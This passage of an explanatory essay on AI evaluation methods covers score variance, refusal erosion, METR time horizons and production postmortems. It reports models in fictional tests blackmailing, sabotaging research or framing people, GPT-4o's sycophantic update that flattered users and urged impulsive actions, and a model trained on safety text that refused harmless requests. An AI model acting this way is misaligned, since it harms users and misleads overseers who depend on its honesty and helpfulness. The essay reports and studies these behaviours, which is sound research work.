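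Differences in score between seeds can also come mostly from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs. With unlimited test questions, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points, so about 93% of the variance came from the limited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance reflected real differences in performance between runs.

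### Training on cases like the test

Two models can also get the same score because one of them practised on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put a model into fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they worked on, misbehaved 22% of the time.

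The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

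Training on a very different dataset produced the same improvement on the dilemmas with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In its examples, a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better in the audits than the one trained on dilemmas. Someone who looked only at the original test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

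Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released products. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas and scored 0% on the same kind of test. The two products differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence for the cause. The audits are Anthropic's own and cover a limited set of situations.

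Training on the test cases also made a good score on the dilemmas weak evidence of how Anthropic's model would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still consider this training sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one particular trick.

### How the last part of pretraining affects later training

So far, the differences have appeared when finished models were given new data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a four-stage experiment on whether models that behave alike can change differently under the same further training.

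1. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining.
2. They made six branches and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already processed. The branches received ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematical text or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers.
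3. They gave every branch the same instruction tuning, which is training on example conversations. The examples included refusals of harmful requests, so all the branches learned to refuse at this stage.
4. They gave every branch the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers, which makes a model more likely to produce the better answer in each pair. The pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target refusal.

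After stage 3, the web and safety branches differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and following instructions. The web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. Lu and colleagues then measured refusal erosion, the drop in the refusal rate during later training:

E = R_before − R_after

A branch that refuses 90% of harmful requests before the training and 60% afterwards has an erosion of 30 points. Measuring the drop separates how much a branch refused at the start from how much of this behaviour it lost. These are the averages over three runs on three sets of harmful requests:

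| Set of requests | Lost by web branch | Lost by safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points | 5.2 points |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points | 8.2 points |

The safety branch started slightly lower and finished higher. About two thirds of the average difference came from XSTest. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a trained classifier that judges the meaning of the answer gave similar results.

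Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Lu and colleagues trained the two branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both improved from near zero to about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. With a different arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. The arithmetic scores alone would not have shown this difference.

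The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two more branches received the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Preference training lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points in the branch that received the safety text last and 35.9 points in the branch that received it first. In this experiment at least, exposure to safety text was not enough by itself to preserve refusal.

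It is less clear what in the safety text gave the protection. Writing about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave almost no protection overall, so the model was probably not just memorising phrases. Mathematical text and the second kind of web text did not help either. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after preference training that branch's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Text about safety may therefore not be the only kind that works, although three runs per branch are too few to show that the two branches were equal. Lu and colleagues found that preference training changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost the same amount, which rules out the simplest explanation for the protection, that the safety branch's weights hardly changed.

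### How well matched the branches were

The six branches may not have been alike before preference training. They were within a few points of one another, and none differed significantly from the safety branch in refusal, but three of the five p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09. A combined test of all six branches gave F = 3.3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 with 18 runs. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the safety branch began below the web branch.

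The test of general ability was also partly uninformative because the safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU therefore could not have distinguished these models even if they differed. Testing with easier questions and more runs before preference training might have revealed differences that Lu and colleagues missed.

In a second model family, Pythia, the web branch also lost more points of refusal than the safety branch (25.3 versus 10.5). However, the safety branch started 4.7 points lower, so the pair was not closely matched, and Lu and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence.

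The effect also fades as the final text becomes a smaller share of pretraining. When the same 500 million tokens came after 49 billion, the safety branch kept 9.1 points more refusal than the web branch on a set of requests that partly overlapped its training text. The advantage was 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. At the original checkpoint, the advantage was still clear when the final text was cut to 50 million tokens, but it almost disappeared at 5 million.

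The safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch and scored 0.9 points lower on four general benchmarks. The harmfulness of the two branches' answers differed at most weakly. So the experiment shows that two similar models can lose a behaviour at different rates, but not that ending pretraining with safety text makes a model safer.

### When a better base model becomes a worse assistant

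More pretraining almost always improves a base model (one that has had no post-training). Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that this advantage can reverse after tuning. They gave the same kind of instruction tuning to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model with 1 billion parameters. Before tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, which put it at about the level of a tuned checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

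Springer and colleagues attribute this to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more its performance drops when its weights are changed. For example, if extra pretraining raises a base model's score from 60 to 61 points but increases the loss from tuning from 3 points to 6, the tuned model's score falls from 57 to 55.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained small models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and beyond a certain point the damage outgrew the benefit of the extra training. With more noise, this point came earlier in pretraining. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern when every model used the same learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. A lower learning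 rate reduced the damage but could also limit how much the model learned from fine-tuning.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining. The small-model experiments also removed this problem.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which they tested at up to 3 trillion training tokens. In the smaller model, the reversal began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. These results don't establish whether that ratio determines when the reversal begins. If it does, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens, far more than they tested.

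The damage also depends on the kind of tuning. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, training a small model to imitate worked mathematics solutions lowered its scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left them almost unchanged.

### Learning aptitude

A developer choosing between base models may care more about how quickly each one learns than about where it starts. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, a November report from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, propose a measure of this called learning aptitude. They tune each model on the same data for one kind of task, test it at several points along the way, and fit a straight line to the scores:

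s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here N is the amount of tuning data so far, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score the line gives at N₀, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. A model with b = 30 and k = 10 reaches a score of 50 with 100 times N₀. A model with b = 40 and k = 4 starts higher but needs about 316 times N₀ to reach 50.

Cai and colleagues compared their own model, 801-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same design. On BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, their model scored 31.32 after the first short round of tuning, while Qwen scored 40.04. But their model gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in data, compared with 3.33 for Qwen, and finished ahead, 48.65 to 46.26. A developer who compared the two only after the first round would have chosen Qwen, which finished with the lower score.

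On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, 801-30B-A3B led Qwen3-30B-A3B from the start, by 26.95 to 0 at the first test and 43.37 to 8.76 at the end. It also had the higher average across 13 benchmarks before tuning, at 73.1% compared with 66.2%. The model with the higher general average therefore finished ahead on both tasks, even though it was not ahead on the first BFCL score.

Two tasks and two models are not enough to show that learning aptitude is a stable property of a model. The slope could change with the tuning data or the learning rate, and scores have a maximum, so the trend cannot stay linear indefinitely. The measure is most useful as a reminder to test at several points instead of one.

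### How well base results predict later gains

Most base models keep their place in the ranking after the same tuning, as Cai and colleagues also found. They tuned six base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens. The models ranked in the same order on 13 general benchmarks after tuning as they had on a partly different set of 13 before it. However, they already differed widely before tuning, with average scores ranging from 56% to 77%. The order changed on five specialised tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context, and the model that had ranked third on the general benchmarks came last.

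Base scores were less useful for predicting the tuned scores of checkpoints from a single training run. Cai and colleagues tuned 23 checkpoints of their model in two groups, 13 earlier and ten later. The rank correlation between scores before and after tuning was 0.80 in the earlier group and 0.44 in the later one. Base scores spanned only 1.2 points in the later group, compared with 2.7 in the earlier one, which probably explains some of the drop in correlation. Among the six earlier checkpoints with the best base scores, which spanned 0.7 points, the correlation was about −0.5. Six checkpoints are too few to conclude that tuning reverses the order, and Cai and colleagues tuned each checkpoint only once.

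Base scores could also make it look as if training had stopped helping when it had not. Between 8.1 trillion and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average base score barely changed, while the score after tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Springer and colleagues found the opposite in OLMo-1B. The newer model is much larger and was tuned differently, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that longer pretraining does not always make tuning less effective.

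A base model's pass@k also gives some indication of its results after reinforcement learning, but in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues it predicted a model's final score better than its improvement. Their 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher than their 1-billion-parameter model, but its gain on competition problems was no larger. Adding more mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain much more than using the larger model did.

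In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared gains on individual problems across 18 post-training runs. Eight runs started from a distilled DeepSeek model and ten from a Qwen model, both with 1.5 billion parameters. The main analysis covered competition mathematics problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. Most of the runs came from different research groups using different methods, so Duan could check whether they improved on the same problems.

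Duan averaged the gains on each problem over separate groups of runs, and the groups largely agreed. Duan used this agreement to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. It was about 0.9 for both base models. But the gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, so which problems improve depends heavily on the model being trained. The two models had very different earlier training and did not go through the same set of runs, so this is not a test of matched models like the one by Lu and colleagues.

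Predicting the gains before training was much harder. The base model's pass probability on a problem correlated only 0.19 with the gain for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. These correlations understate how useful pass probability is for problems in general, because Duan had selected only problems with low pass probabilities. The pass probability of a larger model from the same family was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. The best predictors accounted for only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. They accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, which is easier to forecast because it includes the ability the model already had.

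The pattern shared between runs accounted for only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% to 7%, and most of the rest was specific to the run. A developer can therefore predict which problems tend to improve on average across many runs much better than which will improve in a particular run.

The best predictor of a new run's gains was the gains of another model already trained from the same base. The average correlation between the two was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for a combination of all the signals available before training. If no such model exists, a developer can make a short trial run from each candidate base model and measure the gains directly. The trial should also check behaviour that the training does not reward, since the two branches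 that learned arithmetic equally well differed greatly in how much of their refusal behaviour they lost.

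## Differences that appear only in long tasks

Two models can be almost equally accurate on short questions and far apart on long tasks, because a long task gives small errors many chances to occur. The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match answers. If a task has n independent steps, each with success rate p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. The length that the model completes half the time is

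n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10 steps | 90% | 99% |
| Success on 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| Success on 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 37% |
| Length completed half the time | 69 steps | 693 steps |

On a test of 100 single steps, these two models would typically get 99 and 100 right. An evaluator would need about 1,000 single steps for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. About 16 tasks of 100 steps each would also be enough, but they contain 1,600 steps in total. So if steps were independent, an evaluator could learn as much by testing enough single steps as by running long tasks, and could use the formula to calculate the long-task results. Long tests are necessary when the success rate changes during a task, which can happen because a model can correct its errors or be misled by them.

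The formula also shows why progress can look slower on short tests than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Raising it another quarter of a point doubles the length again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and then tests whether the success rate per step stays constant.

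### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that models were unlikely to fail for lack of knowledge or planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first.

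All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. For a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including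 in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the model's input also reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve it.

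Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate per number was constant, its accuracy per number was between 99.8% and 99.99%, so all four would have scored almost perfectly on a short test. However, a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, so this test is weaker evidence about long chains of dependent steps.

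All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so self-conditioning on a running total is probably a smaller problem for them. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, such as online shopping. They warn that success on their sums is necessary but not sufficient for success on real work.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

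Conversations can go wrong after far fewer steps. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each instruction from existing benchmarks into pieces that together gave the same information. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to have 60. In the split version, the user mentions the melting only at the end, and a model that responds before then will probably give three hours as the answer.

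A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had revealed every piece. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations, and even though the models could make several attempts.

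Laban and colleagues distinguished a model's aptitude, meaning its performance in its best conversations, from its unreliability, meaning the performance gap between its best and worst conversations. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude only slightly but made every model much less reliable. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it.

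Longer interaction reduced the differences in reliability between models here. With complete instructions, the models with higher aptitude were usually also more reliable. When the instructions were split across a conversation, all the models were very unreliable, so a buyer who chose one for its consistency on single questions would have lost much of that advantage.

The simulated users were not typical of real ones. Laban and colleagues think using them understated the problem, because every conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information and the user never went off topic. They inspected several hundred conversations and found simulator errors that counted against the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

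Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in the follow-up *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but argue that this happens because the models misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to solve the task. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop across a range of models. This is consistent with the small loss of aptitude in the original experiment, and it suggests that the drop depends on how a product handles conversations as well as on the model.

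### How METR fits a time horizon

Real tasks do not come in equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR times people on many tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rates:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, S(t) is the chance of success, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which S is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

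Two models with different values of β can therefore swap ranks when the required success rate changes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures from around the release of GPT-5. Before that release, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

GPT-5 then reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting these figures into METR's formula gives the following success rates:

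| Human time for the task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The two models do about equally well on tasks of about 20 minutes, but comparing only their 50% horizons would hide this, because Opus 4.5's is twice as long. The difference in how steeply their success rates fall as tasks get longer could be partly noise, because METR had few long tasks at the time.

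### What the 27-hour horizon averages over

METR's horizons have since grown quickly. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

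Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. On coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are improving on work that is hard to score automatically. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and METR found in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would narrow such intervals, but they are expensive to prepare. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

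The human times are uncertain too. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

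A time horizon is itself an aggregate score, because it combines many kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's, drawn through these two figures, reaches 50% at a little over two hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. A single horizon for research would hide these differences, though task length may explain some of them.

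The gap between two and 27 hours probably reflects the choice of tasks more than the choice of models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks all allowed automatic scoring, did not involve other agents and rarely punished mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. It reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. This is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work, though they could still be accurate for well-defined software tasks. OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement on the two-to-four-hour tasks, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

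### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The idea of independent steps can also be applied to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate would then follow the same rule as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under the rule, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon about 0.25 times the 50% horizon (15 minutes compared with 59).

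Ord compared this curve with METR's for six models and judged that the two fitted about equally well overall, although this curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two. Ord had not run a formal test, and a good fit would not show that tasks consist of independent steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well by treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent.

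In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change. It used a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimate was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and it was significantly below 1 for every model.

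But as Ord had noted in 2025, averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1 even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. Average success is 73% on 15-minute tasks, 45% on one-hour tasks and 42% on 75-minute tasks. The risk of failure appears to drop from 27% in the first 15 minutes to 7% in the 15 minutes after the first hour, even though it is constant within each task. The apparent risk drops because few of the hard tasks still succeed at the longer lengths, so most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

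Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve of the usual shape cannot rule out a rising failure rate, however precise it is. Repeated runs can help, because if the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an hour-long task of the same kind. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true on average, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute. Zhao therefore looked for the task length at which the success rate of one run equals the chance that two runs of a shorter task both succeed. If that length is less than twice the length of the shorter task, the failure rate rises with length.

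None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found a significantly falling failure rate. Zhao compared runs from different batches to avoid counting faults shared by runs that started together. In this comparison, the failure rate rose significantly for all five frontier models in the older of two data releases. In the newer release, it rose for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. However, when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, the result was not significant for any of the ten frontier models in the newer release.

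A rising rate could mean that errors lead to more errors, as in the running-total experiment, or that difficulty increases faster with task length for AI than for people. METR's data cannot separate these two explanations, but running the same task at several lengths would.

The dispute matters most to users who need very high reliability. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Users who need 99% success would therefore have to measure that horizon on short tasks, because they can't use either curve to estimate it from results near 50%.

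### Running a business for a simulated year

Some tests run long enough for an agent's early decisions to affect its later results. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts for a simulated year, and in a competitive version, several agents each run their own machine.

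Long tests are sensitive to rare mistakes from which an agent never recovers. Suppose agent A has a 0.2% chance of such a mistake each day and agent B a 0.02% chance. Over 30 days, 6% of A's runs and 0.6% of B's would fail this way, so an evaluator who ran each agent five times would probably see no such failures. Over a year, 52% of A's runs and 7% of B's would fail. An evaluator would need about a dozen year-long runs of each agent to confirm even that difference.

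These benchmarks mainly score agents by their accumulated profit or final balance, and an average of these scores hides how much they vary from run to run. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also measures separate parts of the operation and tracks how performance changes over time and with the size of the business. An evaluator interested in collapse should also report the worst runs and the day each one started to go wrong.

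### Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

Two agents that fail equally often on long tasks can fail in different ways. One may make the same mistake every time, and the other a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across repeated runs, and variance, the part that changes:

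error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its incoherence is 1. This matters for safety because a powerful system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would pose a different danger from one that failed erratically.

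Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will remove the problem. If this pattern of growing incoherence holds for longer tasks, serious failures of AI agents may resemble industrial accidents more than deliberate plans.

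The measure does not fully support that conclusion, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If squared bias falls from 80 to 10 while variance falls from 20 to 10, total error drops by four fifths, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. A model could therefore become more incoherent by losing its systematic errors faster than its random ones. Harder problems may also cause both longer reasoning and more scattered answers, in which case the longer reasoning would not be the cause of the scatter.

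Variable results can also come from purposeful behaviour. In Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. If it had the same 22% chance of misbehaving in every dilemma, and the evaluator scored good behaviour as 0 and misbehaviour as 1, its squared bias would be 0.05 and its variance 0.17. Its incoherence would be 78%, even if it followed a deliberate plan each time it misbehaved. To tell an accident from a plan, an investigator would have to examine what the agent did during the failed runs.

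## Problems in live services that averages missed

After releasing a model, a company continues to retrain it, edit its standing instructions and move requests between servers, while users bring tasks that no benchmark contains. Several companies have explained publicly how one of these changes went wrong even though their usual checks looked good.

These accounts are a biased sample. Companies rarely write about faults they catch before release, so if averages caught 95 of every 100 faults, the public would hear mostly about the other five. Faults that neither the tests nor the users noticed are also missing. The cases can show how an average misses a problem, but not how often it does.

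### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small group of users the new version and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style.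 OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up shows that one answer pleased the user at that moment. Flattery can please users more than frankness, and any harm tends to come later, for example when a user acts on a bad plan the model praised. The update had also added these ratings to the training reward, so the A/B test partly measured what training had already encouraged. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

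Breaking the ratings down by topic or type of user might not have revealed the problem, because the ratings themselves favoured agreeable answers. The fault was mainly a missing measurement, rather than too much averaging of a good one. Prompts in which the user is wrong and wants agreement would have tested for the problem directly.

OpenAI noticed the problem from early usage and feedback within two days of completing the rollout, and then restored the previous version. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and gave hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

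### Faults in a small share of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August 2025. From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

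About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected was smaller because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 100 has a 55% chance of at least one bad answer. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got many bad answers in a row while others saw normal performance, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

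Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Suppose accuracy was 20 points lower on the misconfigured servers. Average accuracy over all requests would fall by 0.16 points when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when it affected 16%. If two runs disagree on a fifth of the items, a 1,000-item test reliably detects only drops of 4 points or more. A 200-item test sent only to the misconfigured servers would easily have detected the 20-point drop.

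Users found the problem first, but their complaints in early August looked like normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic began an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A workaround that engineers had added for a related error in December 2024 had also hidden a deeper error, which they exposed when they removed the workaround in August 2025. Anthropic has since developed tests that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

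Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions idle for more than an hour |
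| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality on three models |

The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the decline at first, and the instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test, in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when they removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of tests.

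The other two changes show why it matters whose use the tests represent. Anthropic's tests had correctly found that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results much faster, but many users preferred the slower, better results. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but they were ordinary for the developer Simon Willison, who had 11 sessions open while reading the company's report and often worked in old ones, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*.

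### The prime-number test

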